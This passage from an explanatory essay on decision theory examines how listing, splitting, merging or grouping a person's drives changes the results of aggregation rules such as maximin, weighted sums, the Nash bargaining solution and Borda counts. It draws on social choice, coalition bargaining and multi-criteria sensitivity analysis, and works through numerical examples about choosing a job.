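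Each rule avoids the contradiction at a different step. Maximin ranks X and Z as equally good. Leximin ranks Y above X once comfort is split into two drives. Unanimity does not rank X against Y. A weighted sum with conserved weight gives ambition 1/2 and ease and quiet 1/4 each, so X and Y both score 1.5 and Z scores 1.75. It can rank Z above Y because ambition now has more weight than quiet, so swapping their scores changes the total.

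The proof also requires ease and quiet to disagree once Z is added, so they were never true copies and merely agreed about X and Y. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct whenever some possible option has different outcomes in them, but expects this to enormously increase the number of states. Applying the same test to drives would also increase their number, just as the badly paid fellowship separated money, status and mastery.

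For drives, the theorem looks like a good reason to use weights. Rules without weights are either indecisive or insensitive to most of what the person wants, and they protect only against exact copies, which are the easiest duplicates to find. Maximin makes most sense for a few broad motives that the person can't bear to neglect, such as health, and least sense for a long list that includes minor preferences, such as wanting a window seat.

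Unanimity is still useful for removing options before another rule chooses among the rest. In the earlier Borda example, it would have removed the lower-paid post, and home would have won by three points to two. The lower-paid post would have remained an option if it had come with a shorter commute that even one drive preferred.

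## Merging drives and combining them in stages

Few people could weigh thirty drives against each other at once. Someone with a long list will usually group them under headings such as work, comfort and family, judge how good each option is under each heading, and then combine those judgments. Combining in two stages can give a different result from combining all the drives at once. The result then depends on how the drives were grouped, as well as on which drives were listed.

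### When the stages make no difference

*An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers 2005) studies the same problem in elections, with voting districts in place of headings. The first stage applies a voting rule within each district. The second replaces every voter's vote with their district's result and applies the rule again. If the outcome always matches that of a direct vote, the rule has what Chambers calls representative consistency. Nobody can then change the outcome by redrawing the districts (gerrymandering).

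When the votes are numbers, a large family of averages has this property. To calculate one, we choose a continuous, strictly increasing function *φ*, apply it to every number, take the average, and then reverse *φ*. For drives with utilities *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ and weights that add up to one, an option's score is

*M* = *φ*⁻¹(*w*₁*φ*(*u*₁) + … + *w*ₙ*φ*(*u*ₙ))

If *φ* leaves numbers unchanged, this is the ordinary weighted average. If *φ* is the logarithm, it is the weighted geometric mean *u*₁^*w*₁ × … × *u*ₙ^*w*ₙ. The Nash solution maximises this mean when gains are measured from zero.

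Chambers gives every voter the same weight, but the reasoning also works with unequal weights. Suppose the drives in a group *G* have a total weight of *W*, and we calculate the group's score *M*_G with the same *φ* and the weights *w*ᵢ/*W*. Then

*W* × *φ*(*M*_G) = the sum of *w*ᵢ*φ*(*u*ᵢ) over the drives in *G*

The group therefore adds as much to the final total as its members would have added separately. This also holds for groups within groups, as long as every stage uses the same kind of average and each group's weight is the sum of its members' weights.

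When we merged comfort and family into "private life" at the start, we gave the merged drive the right utilities but only one drive's weight, and the post narrowly won. If the merged drive has the weight of two drives, home stays in first place.

### Facets under the Nash solution

Using different averages at the two stages can change the winner even when the weights are right. Suppose job P pays well and has light duties, but its office is noisy. Job H pays less and is more tiring, but its office is quieter. Comfort has two facets, ease and quiet.

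| Job | Ambition | Ease | Quiet | Comfort (plain average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ambition and comfort each have a weight of 1/2. If comfort is a single drive and gains are measured from zero, P's Nash score is 0.8^(1/2) × 0.5^(1/2). Squaring the scores removes the roots without changing the ranking. The squared scores are 0.40 for P and 0.30 for H, so P wins.

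If ease and quiet are listed separately, with a weight of 1/4 each, P's squared score is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.24. H's is still 0.30, so H now wins. A weighted sum gives P 0.65 and H 0.55 on both lists.

The winner under Nash changes because we took a plain average of ease and quiet but combined comfort with ambition by a geometric mean. If we also use the geometric mean within comfort, P's comfort is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and H wins whether or not the facets are listed separately.

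A geometric mean is never higher than the plain average of the same numbers, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. Splitting a drive whose utility was a plain average can therefore lower an option's Nash score but never raise it. For example, if P's office were so noisy that quiet got 0, listing the facets separately would give P a score of 0, however small the weight of quiet. If comfort were kept as one drive, with a plain average of 0.45, P would still beat H by 0.36 to 0.30.

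The geometric mean isn't always the right way to merge facets. If light duties make up for noise, 0.5 describes P's comfort better than 0.3. Ease and quiet should then stay inside comfort, because listing them separately would treat a trade-off the person readily accepts as a conflict between drives. If noise spoils the day however light the duties are, 0.3 is more accurate. The person can settle this by asking how much easier a job would have to be to make up for a noisy office.

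### Stretching a merged drive's scale

Weighted sums don't have this problem with facets, but they can go wrong if a modeller puts every drive on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose three drives have equal weights and these utilities for three options:

| Drive | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

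The first option wins. If the modeller merges A and B into one drive with their average utilities, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and a weight of 2/3, the weighted sums stay the same. But if the modeller then rescales the merged drive's utilities to run from 0 to 1, they become 0, 0 and 1. The weighted sums are then 0.33, 0.17 and 0.67, so the third option wins.

A and B disagree so strongly about the first two options that their average is nearly the same for all three. After the stretch, a difference of 0.1 in that average counts twice as much as the difference between C's best and worst options, because the merged drive has twice C's weight. To cancel this effect, the modeller would have to multiply the merged drive's weight by its range before the stretch, which reduces the weight from 2/3 to about 0.07. The sums would then be 0.33, 0.17 and 0.07, each 0.33 lower than the original, so the first option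 would win again.

This is consistent with the rule from decision analysis that an objective's weight is the sum of the weights beneath it. Under that rule, the weight reflects a move from the worst level to the best level on every part at once. None of the three options is best for both A and B, so the merged drive's range over these options is much smaller than that move. A modeller can either keep the original scale and add up the weights, or stretch the scale and ask the person again how much the new range matters.

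The error is largest when a heading contains opposing drives, because their average varies least. It disappears when the merged drives are exact copies, because their average has the same range as each drive.

### A majority of majorities

If each group reports only its preferred option, even less information reaches the second stage. Suppose a person has nine equally weighted drives and must choose between the post and home.

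| Heading | Drives that prefer the post | Drives that prefer home |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Money, status | Mastery |
| Family | Children's education, help for parents | Time with the children |
| Comfort | None | Ease, quiet, sleep |

Home wins a direct vote by five to four. But if the drives vote within their headings first, the post wins two to one in both work and family, and so wins by two headings to one. Weighting each heading by its number of drives doesn't change the result, because each has three.

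The result also depends on which drives are grouped together. Money, children's education and help for parents all require an income, so someone might group them together. Mastery, time with the children and ease all take free time and could form a second group, leaving status, quiet and sleep for the third. The first group then chooses the post and the other two choose home, so home wins. With more stages, a smaller minority can win. If 27 drives are divided into three groups, each with three subgroups of three drives, eight drives can be enough, because they can win two of the three votes at every level.

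No other way of counting the votes solves this. *Consistent representative democracy* (Chambers 2008) considers rules that choose from a finite list of options, treat all voters alike and respect a unanimous vote. Among these, only rules that let each voter veto certain options have representative consistency.

The case of two options shows why. Suppose one drive prefers the post, another prefers home, and the rule picks home. Now add a second drive that prefers the post. If we group one of the post's supporters with home's supporter, that group chooses home, so we replace both of their votes with home. That leaves one vote for the post and two for home. Grouping the vote for the post with one of the votes for home turns it into a vote for home too. The vote is now unanimous, so home must win. The same steps work for any number of drives, so a single drive can secure home against all the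 others. If the rule had picked the post at the start, a single drive could secure the post instead.

One solution is to let groups report more detail than a single option. Chambers proves that if votes are split between two options, with at least one vote for each, a rule with these properties must give either the same result for every proportion of votes or a different result for each proportion. There are infinitely many possible proportions, so a rule that responds to them at all needs infinitely many possible results. In the example, the work group could report "two thirds for the post" instead of "the post". The three groups would then report 2/3, 2/3 and 0 for the post, which average to 4/9, the same as in the direct vote.

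Chambers also shows that, with two options, such a rule can come as close as we like to majority voting if its results are lotteries. For instance, suppose an option with a share *p* of the votes wins with probability *p*¹⁰/(*p*¹⁰ + (1 − *p*)¹⁰). Home's five votes out of nine then give it a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the votes are first combined within each heading, the post has a 99.9 per cent chance under work and under family, and zero under comfort. The rule converts these chances back into vote shares of two thirds, two thirds and zero, then averages them. The post's average share is 4/9, so home again has a 90 per cent chance. Rounding 99.9 per cent up to 100 would lose the information that one drive under work and one under family had disagreed.

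With more than two options, Chambers finds that proportional representation is essentially the only natural method. For drives, this means the result for each heading should be the share of its weight that supports each option, much as a party sends delegates to Newberry and Ord's parliament in proportion to its support.

### Splitting a subagent in a logarithmic pool

In the model of Lee and colleagues, splitting a subagent leaves the larger agent unchanged if pooling the parts gives back the original subagent and the parts divide its weight among them. This lemma has a short proof because logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean of probabilities.

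Suppose a subagent *P*₁ has weight *β*₁, and its parts *P*₁₁, …, *P*₁ₘ have weights *β*₁₁, …, *β*₁ₘ that add up to *β*₁. Pooling the parts on their own, with the weights *β*₁ⱼ/*β*₁, gives *P*₁ back. We take *β*₁ outside the exponents:

*P*₁₁^*β*₁₁ × … × *P*₁ₘ^*β*₁ₘ = (*P*₁₁^(*β*₁₁/*β*₁) × … × *P*₁ₘ^(*β*₁ₘ/*β*₁))^*β*₁

The expression in brackets is a constant multiple of *P*₁, so the new subagents together contribute a constant multiple of *P*₁^*β*₁. Before the split, *P*₁ contributed *P*₁^*β*₁. The constant disappears when we rescale the probabilities to add up to one, so the result is the same.

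The parts can differ greatly from one another as long as pooling them gives back the original. But the lemma covers only the combined probabilities, and a split can still change whether each member benefits from the combination.

### When the whole gains and its parts lose

In this model, a subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Lee and colleagues measure what a subagent *P*ᵢ gains by joining a larger agent *P* as the change in its expected utility when *P* replaces its own probabilities:

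gain = E_*P*[log *P*ᵢ] − E_*P*ᵢ[log *P*ᵢ]

Theorem 14 of their paper shows that a subagent can gain while one of its parts loses, even if the split leaves the larger agent unchanged. In an invented example that uses the method of their proof, a person's drives for family and comfort have equal weights, and the family drive consists of a wish to be with the children and a wish to provide for them.

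| Subagent | Home | Part-time | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Comfort | 0.781 | 0.169 | 0.050 |
| Family and comfort pooled | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Being with the children | 0.833 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| Providing for the children | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

Pooling the last two rows with equal weights gives the family row, so the lemma applies. Family's expected utility rises by 0.119, from −1.030 on its own to −0.911 in the pool, because the pool makes home, its favourite, more likely. But the wish to provide for the children loses 0.447, and the wish to be with them loses 0.388.

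Both parts can lose because each is compared with the probabilities it would set alone. Family is compared with its own probabilities, which are already a compromise between the two parts. If we measure the parts from that compromise instead, being with the children gains 0.373 and providing for them loses 0.135, which average to family's gain of 0.119.

Lee and colleagues also show that if every member of a group gains, we can always split one of them so that a part loses and the pool stays the same. They do this by making one part assign some outcome a probability close to zero. That outcome's probability in the pool doesn't change, so the part's loss can be as large as we like. But if the parts are similar enough to a member that gains, they all gain too.

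A person who accepts a compromise only if every drive gains from it might therefore accept it when "family" is listed as one drive but reject it when family's two parts are listed separately. Like unanimity, this test becomes harder to satisfy as the list gets longer. The pooled probabilities don't have this problem.

### Near-duplicates can't all gain

Lee and colleagues consider whether someone could make a group look harmonious by listing one agent several times. If exact copies replace a member and split its weight, each copy gains as much as the member did. But if the whole group consists of copies of one agent, the pool is identical to each copy and none of them gains.

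Slightly different versions don't help either. Suppose the subagents are small variations on a fixed pool *P*, so that each *P*ᵢ is proportional to *P* × e^(*εh*ᵢ), where *ε* is small and *h*ᵢ describes how the subagent differs from *P*. For the subagents to pool to *P*, the weighted sum of the *h*ᵢ must be zero. To a first approximation, each subagent's gain is

−*ε* × Cov_*P*(*h*ᵢ, log *P*)

The covariance is positive if the subagent leans further than the pool towards the outcomes that the pool already favours. Since the weighted sum of the *h*ᵢ is zero, so is the weighted sum of these gains. Unless all the covariances are zero, some subagent therefore loses when *ε* is small enough.

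For example, we treat the family row from the table as the whole agent and split it into two near-copies with equal weights. We multiply the probability of home by 1.05 for one copy, divide it by 1.05 for the other, and rescale. The first copy loses about 0.009 and the second gains about 0.008.

The result doesn't apply to larger differences. With at least three outcomes, Lee and colleagues construct groups of any size in which every member gains. Each member gives a high probability to one shared outcome, a small probability to its own private outcome, and almost none to the others' private outcomes. Pooling nearly eliminates the private outcomes and makes the shared one more likely. So for every drive on a list to gain, there must be some real differences between the drives.

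### The joint-bargaining paradox

People who form a group and negotiate as one can each end up with less than if they had bargained separately. Suppose three people with equal weight in the Nash solution bargain over how to divide a sum of money. Each gets a third. If two of them join together and count as one bargainer, the pair gets half, or a quarter for each member, and the outsider's share rises from a third to a half.

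John Harsanyi described this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977. It is a paradox because people usually expect to be stronger in a group. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, report Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation that treating the group as a single bargainer turns several "rights to talk" into one, which benefits the outsiders.

Chae and Heidhues proposed a solution in 2004 that applies the Nash solution both within groups and between them. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, give the formula. If *c*ᵢ is the number of members in bargainer *i*'s group, the solution maximises

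*g*₁^(1/*c*₁) × … × *g*ₙ^(1/*c*ₙ)

where *g*ᵢ is bargainer *i*'s gain over the disagreement point. The exponents in each group add up to one, so all groups have the same total weight. Suppose ambition, comfort and family divide a person's free time, and comfort and family form a group called "private life". The formula gives ambition half of the time and the other two a quarter each. Without the group, each would get a third.

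Bergantiños and colleagues also describe a negotiation that leads to this solution. A group is chosen at random, then a member of that group, who proposes an agreement. If anyone refuses, the talks either start again or break down for good. As the chance of a breakdown approaches zero, the result approaches Chae and Heidhues's solution, provided that each party's strategy doesn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The "right to talk" in this negotiation is the chance of making the proposal. With three separate bargainers, each has a one in three chance. After two of them merge, each member of the pair has a one in four chance and the outsider has a one in two chance.

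The paradox does not hold in every bargaining model. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) studies a negotiation in which all players keep the same chance to make proposals when they join a group. Each group's weight is then proportional to its size, and the paradox disappears in convex games, where a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* (Chae and Heidhues) shows that two parties who negotiate in separate markets can even gain bargaining power by merging, as when cable operators in two cities negotiate with broadcasters.

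### Is the paradox a problem for drives?

When grouped drives are duplicates, their loss of influence is desirable. Under the unweighted Nash solution, listing comfort twice, as "rest" and "relaxation", cut ambition's share of the free time to a third. Putting the two names in one group restores the equal split between comfort and ambition.

Chae and Heidhues derive their solution partly from a property of groups whose members are all in the same position. One member can bargain on behalf of such a group and get what each member would have got if they had all taken part. If the group consists of copies of one drive, the modeller can therefore list that drive once or several times without changing the result.

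But comfort and family are different motives, and combining them under "private life" reduces each one's share from a third to a quarter, even though nothing about the person has changed. Whoever listed the drives may have added the heading only to make the list tidier.

People who lose by belonging to a group can often leave it. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga model this choice by letting each member of a group stay or negotiate alone. The payoffs follow the Owen value, a formula for dividing a joint gain among players in groups. If the members switch one at a time, and only when they benefit, they always reach an arrangement in which none of them would benefit from switching alone. In the example with three bargainers, either member of the pair would leave, since negotiating alone raises that member's share from a quarter to a third.

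The paradox matters less when groups are fixed and members can't leave, as Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues note in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, an earlier version of their paper. Their example is a negotiation about greenhouse gases between countries, each of which is a group of local governments. Drives can't leave their groups either, but the groups aren't fixed, because a describer can redraw them at any time.

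### Counting groups or counting members

In Chae and Moulin's solutions, a group of *c* members has power proportional to *c*^*α*. When *α* is 0, every group has the same power, as in Chae and Heidhues's solution. When *α* is 1, a group has as much power as its members would have in total if they were separate.

If we use these powers as exponents in the Nash solution, the three bargainers get the following shares after two of them merge:

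| *α* | Each member of the pair | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1/2 | 0.293 | 0.414 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

In this example, the paradox occurs at any setting below 1. Above 1, merging is an advantage, so whoever describes the drives could strengthen two of them by grouping them together.

No value of *α* completely removes the influence of the person describing the drives. If *α* is above 0, adding another name for a drive increases its group's power. If *α* is anything other than 1, splitting a group in two changes the total power of its members. For example, when *α* is 1/2, a group of four has a power of 2, but two groups of two have a combined power of about 2.83. When *α* is 0, the number of names in a group therefore has no effect but the number of groups does, and when *α* is 1, the reverse is true.

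No single *α* is right for every group of three drives, because groups of the same size can overlap by different amounts. Three names for one motive need an *α* of 0, and three unrelated motives need an *α* of 1. A group that contains both duplicates and separate motives needs a value in between. Suppose "work" consists of money, status and mastery, but money and status are nearly the same, so the group should count as about two drives. Since 3^0.63 is about 2, *α* would have to be 0.63.

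Conserved weights avoid this problem because they don't depend on the number of members. With these weights, the Nash solution gives the same result after adding another name for status or dividing work into two headings, provided that each heading's gain is the weighted geometric mean of its members' gains. If comfort and family are grouped under "private life", for example, each keeps a weight of one third, and the group has a weight of two thirds. Ambition still gets a third of the free time, as it did before the grouping.

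## Testing whether a result depends on how the drives were listed

Anyone can check a finished recommendation by changing the list of drives and recalculating, though ideally the checker is someone who did not write the original list. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues note in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies* that people involved in public decisions may add objectives that favour the option they already prefer. For government decisions, the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends a reviewer who is independent of the programme.

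### The procedure

Before changing anything, the tester records the winner, the runner-up and the lead. For a weighted sum, the lead is the difference between the two scores. For the Nash solution it is the difference between their logarithms, and for maximin the difference between the two lowest utilities. The tester then makes each of these changes separately, going back to the original list each time:

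1. Copy each drive in turn, so that it has three entries that share its weight.
2. Divide each drive in turn into three parts that share its gain.
3. Refine each drive for which the person can name facets. The facets' utilities should average to the drive's own, because otherwise the test changes the drive as well as the list.
4. Merge the two closest drives and add up their weights.
5. Add a near-copy of each option that every drive ranks just below the original. Measure the lead over the best option outside the pair.
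6. As a control, double the weight of one drive. This is a real change in what the person wants, so a good rule should respond to it.

To find the closest pair, the tester can measure distances between the drives' utilities or calculate correlations, as Marttunen and colleagues do for objectives. They warn that two objectives may correlate strongly because they overlap, because one is a means to the other, or because both depend on a common cause. Comfort and family have a correlation of 0.98 in the example, but this is probably because both benefit from free time. With only three options, a high correlation is also weak evidence that two drives are related at all.

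### The example, tested

Suppose the person gives ambition a weight of 0.4, comfort 0.35 and family 0.25. The weighted sum is 0.585 for home, 0.56 for part-time work and 0.505 for the post. Part-time work comes first under both maximin and the weighted Nash solution with gains measured from zero. Its Nash score is about 18 per cent higher than home's.

The table gives the winner and its lead after each change. It includes the unweighted Nash solution to show what happens when every entry has the same exponent. In the weighted sum, each part of a divided drive has the drive's full weight and a third of its utilities.

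| Change | Weighted sum | Weighted Nash | Unweighted Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.164 | Part-time, 0.223 | Part-time, 0.30 |
| Ambition copied | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.164 | Part-time, 0.028 | Part-time, 0.30 |
| Comfort copied | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.164 | Home, 0.352 | Part-time, 0.30 |
| Family copied | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.164 | Home, 0.588 | Part-time, 0.30 |
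| Ambition divided | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.164 | Part-time, 0.028 | Post, 0.03 |
| Comfort divided | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.164 | Home, 0.352 | Home and part-time tie |
| Family divided | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.164 | Home, 0.588 | Home and part-time tie |
| Ambition refined | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.269 | Post, 0.377 | Post and part-time tie |
| Comfort refined | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.062 | Home, 0.652 | Home and part-time tie |
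| Comfort and family merged | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.163 | Part-time, 0.322 | Part-time, 0.26 |
| Near-copy of part-time work added | Home, 0.025 | Part-time, 0.164 | Part-time, 0.223 | Part-time, 0.30 |
| Control: ambition's weight doubled | Post, 0.075 | Part-time, 0.063 | Part-time, 0.223 | Part-time, 0.30 |

Ambition's facets are money, status and mastery, with the same utilities as before. Comfort's facets are ease and quiet. Ease has a utility of 0.3 for the post, 0.8 for home and 1.0 for part-time work, and quiet has utilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 for the same options.

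With three copies of ambition, the unweighted Nash solution still picks part-time work, by 0.045 to 0.044. With a fourth copy, the post wins by 0.039 to 0.023. A tester who stopped at three copies and looked only at the winner would have missed how close the result was. Testing only ambition would also have been misleading, because a single extra copy of comfort or family makes home win.

The lead can grow even as the list gets more lopsided. When ambition is listed twice, part-time work's lead rises from 0.223 to 0.616, because home has fallen far behind and the post has not yet caught up. It is therefore worth recording the runner-up too.

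### A stable result with a thin lead

Home has the highest weighted sum on every list in the table, but its lead is small. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), which compares retired coal sites in the United States, calculates the smallest change in each criterion's weight that would reverse the order of two sites. For a drive, this change is the lead divided by the difference between the two options' utilities for that drive.

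For ambition, part-time work is worth 0.3 more than home, so ambition's weight would have to rise by 0.025/0.3, or about 0.083. That is a 21 per cent increase, from 0.4 to 0.483. After normalising, ambition's share would rise from 40 to just under 45 per cent.

A new list could easily cause a shift of this size if the person weighted the drives again. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) asked local residents and university students to weight differently structured value trees in a real case about regulating a lake and river, and tested whether instruction and training would reduce bias. Most students avoided the splitting bias, but nearly all residents gave an attribute more total weight when it was split into more parts. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018)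 examined 61 environmental and energy decisions and concluded that the hierarchy's structure can substantially influence the weights.

The table can't reveal this problem because it keeps each drive's total weight fixed by calculation, so it tests only the rule. A tester should therefore also show the person a longer list and ask for all the weights again, to see whether the weights themselves change.

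### Reading the failures

If copying a drive changes the winner, the likely cause is the weights. In the unweighted Nash solution, each new entry for comfort gives it another full exponent, and dividing one exponent among the entries fixes this. If the winner changes even when the copies share the original weight, the problem is in the aggregation rule. Following the strongest drive is one rule with this problem.

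Failures after dividing a drive need more care because the modeller may have made an arithmetic mistake. If the modeller gives each part a third of the drive's utilities and also a third of its weight, the weighted sum picks home when ambition is divided, the post when comfort is divided, and part-time work when family is divided. Correcting the weights or the scale fixes this. Maximin fails in the table for a different reason: it treats each part's small share of the gain as hardship, and changing the weights in the table would not affect that.

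Splitting a drive can expose a real disagreement within it. When comfort is split into ease and quiet, part-time work is excellent for ease but poor for quiet, perhaps because the neighbours renovate in the afternoons. The split reduces part-time work's lead over home under the weighted Nash solution from 0.164 to 0.062. In a weighted majority vote, home wins by 0.6 to 0.4 before the split, but part-time work wins by 0.575 to 0.425 afterwards because ease, like ambition, prefers it. Adjusting comfort's total weight would hide this disagreement without resolving it, since the person has to decide whether an easier week makes up for the noise.

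If merging drives changes a weighted sum, the modeller has probably failed to add their weights together or has stretched the merged drive's scale. Under other rules, merging can itself change the result. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) describes a method that sorts cars by whether they meet the required levels on enough criteria. Grouping four of the criteria under "performance" and "safety" makes the selection stricter. A person's choice of jobs could become stricter in a similar way if they counted a job as comfortable only when it satisfied every facet of comfort.

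Adding a near-copy of an option has no effect in the table because all four rules score each option separately. The Borda count fails this test, as it did with the lower-paid post, because adding a slightly worse part-time job moves part-time work ahead of home. Removing an option can also change the order of the others. In an example from the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), four countries have Borda scores of 13, 12, 11 and 6. Without the last country, the other three score 6, 7 and 8, which reverses their order.

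When a rule that scores options separately fails this test, the tester should check whether the scale or the disagreement point depends on the available options. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) points out that a ranking depends on the scoring scales if the weights stay the same. If a modeller stretches every drive's utilities to run from 0 to 1, home leads part-time work by 0.070. Adding a version of the post with a longer commute, worth 0.1 to comfort instead of 0.2, reduces the lead to 0.054, although nobody would choose the new version.

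The control detects rules that pass for the wrong reason. Maximin gives the same result however often we copy a drive, but it also gives the same result when ambition really becomes twice as important, so its stability under copying isn't evidence that it handles the weights well.

### Tests on real decisions

Marttunen and colleagues trace one simple test to the decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa, who suggested asking whether leaving out an objective could change the best course of action. Marttunen's team believes few analysts use this test because the question is hard to answer in one's head, so the team recalculates the results instead.

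One of their cases concerned wastewater systems near Zürich, with 13 options and ten stakeholders. They made three shorter lists of objectives. Two lists each left out a different set of three objectives, and the third left out all six. After each removal, they rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one. With all six objectives removed, the top option changed for only one stakeholder, whose first and second choices swapped places. For seven of the ten stakeholders, the three best options stayed in the same order.

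This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Marttunen and colleagues deliberately removed objectives that seemed less relevant or had little effect on the ranking. They also used data from a completed project, so the stakeholders never weighted the shorter lists themselves. None of the three lists split an objective into parts. The result shows that dropping minor entries, such as a preference for window seats, can be safe, but it is weak evidence about the effect of entering ambition three times.

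The OECD handbook describes a harsher test of an index that ranks countries by technological achievement. The analysts left out one of its eight indicators at a time and varied the scales, the weights, the experts who supplied the weights, and the rule for combining the scores. They combined these changes at random. On average, the 23 countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. The choice of combining rule had the largest effect by itself, followed by the choice of which indicator to leave out.

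The separate effects accounted for only about half of the variation, and the rest came from combinations of changes. Testing one change at a time can therefore miss a problem. In our example, the weighted Nash solution still picks part-time work if we only refine comfort, or if we only reduce ambition's weight to 0.35 and raise the others in proportion. If we do both, it picks home by a margin of 0.010.

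When the analysts kept to a weighted sum, the index became much more stable. The OECD advises developers to agree on an aggregation rule first, warning that if they disagree, "it is highly unlikely that a robust index will emerge". That is sensible for an organisation that has to publish a ranking, but someone choosing a job has reason to be more careful, because settling on a rule removes the disagreement from the results without showing that the rule was right.

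Software can do much of this work. The Swiss research institute Eawag offers an app called ValueDecisions, which tests a decision with different weights, value functions and rules. Another program, COINr, can produce many versions of an index with some indicators left out, as its *Chapter 14 Sensitivity analysis* explains. A spreadsheet is enough for three drives and three options.

### When reasonable lists disagree

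Correcting the errors may still leave several defensible lists that lead to different recommendations. The simplest response is to report all the results. Similarly, the Government Analysis Function suggests that when a group can't reach a consensus, the model and its output should represent the variation in its members' preferences. A person would learn that home comes out slightly ahead under the weighted sum, while part-time work leads by a larger margin under the weighted Nash solution. The person must still choose between them, and the range of results depends on which lists the tester thought of.

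A percentage can make the range look more objective than it is. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) describes a dean who compares students by sampling 100,000 sets of weights and recording how often each student ranks above another.

These shares, which *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* calls "pairwise winning indices", depend on the list when the sampling treats all possible weights as equally likely. With ambition, comfort and family on the list, home has a higher weighted sum than part-time work for 70 per cent of all possible weights. If ambition has three entries, the figure drops to 25 per cent, because random weights then give ambition three fifths of the total on average. To avoid this, the tester should first sample total weights for the original drives, then divide each total among that drive's entries.

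A more cautious response is to keep only the conclusions that hold on every list. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) calls one option necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every value function that fits the person's stated preferences, and possibly preferred if this holds under at least one such function. We can apply the same definitions with lists and rules in place of value functions. If we leave out the control, part-time work beats the post on every list in the table under both the weighted sum and the weighted Nash solution, so the person can reject the post with some confidence.

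The drawback is that each additional list can remove a conclusion but never add one. Home also beats the post on nearly every list under these two rules. The exception is the weighted Nash solution with ambition refined, where home has a value of 0.0 for the money drive and therefore a score of zero. That one questionable entry is enough to remove the conclusion, so the tester should check such entries before letting them rule anything out.

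The person can also look for better evidence about the weights. Under the Government Analysis Function's guide, an analyst may return to the weighting step as a result of the sensitivity analysis. The person's comparisons of whole options, including jobs they have already turned down, can provide such evidence. In *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) work backwards from such comparisons to find every list of criteria that can reproduce them and has no unnecessary entries. They call a criterion "core" if it appears in all of these lists and "redundant" if it appears in none.

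Several lists may fit the same comparisons, so this method won't always identify a single list. It can also mislead if the drives include copies. If money and status are exact copies, a list without unnecessary entries contains at most one of them. Neither would then be core, even if every list had to include one of the two. A tester should look for groups of drives that can replace one another before concluding that none of them is essential.

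It helps to work out beforehand what new evidence could change. Suppose we vary ambition's share and keep comfort and family in the ratio of 7 to 5. The weighted sum and the weighted Nash solution then recommend:

| Ambition's share of the weight | Weighted sum | Weighted Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Below 27% | Home | Home |
| 27% to 45% | Home | Part-time |
| 45% to 47% | Part-time | Part-time |
| 47% to 61% | Post | Part-time |
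| Above 61% | Post | Post |

With ambition's share at 40 per cent, better evidence about ambition would settle the matter only if it moved that share below 27 per cent, above 61 per cent, or to between 45 and 47 per cent. Otherwise the person still has to choose between the rules. That choice depends on whether more comfort and family time at home can fully make up for how little home offers ambition. If they can, the weighted sum is the better guide, and home wins narrowly. If a large shortfall for one drive matters more than an equal gain for another, the person has a reason to prefer part-time work.
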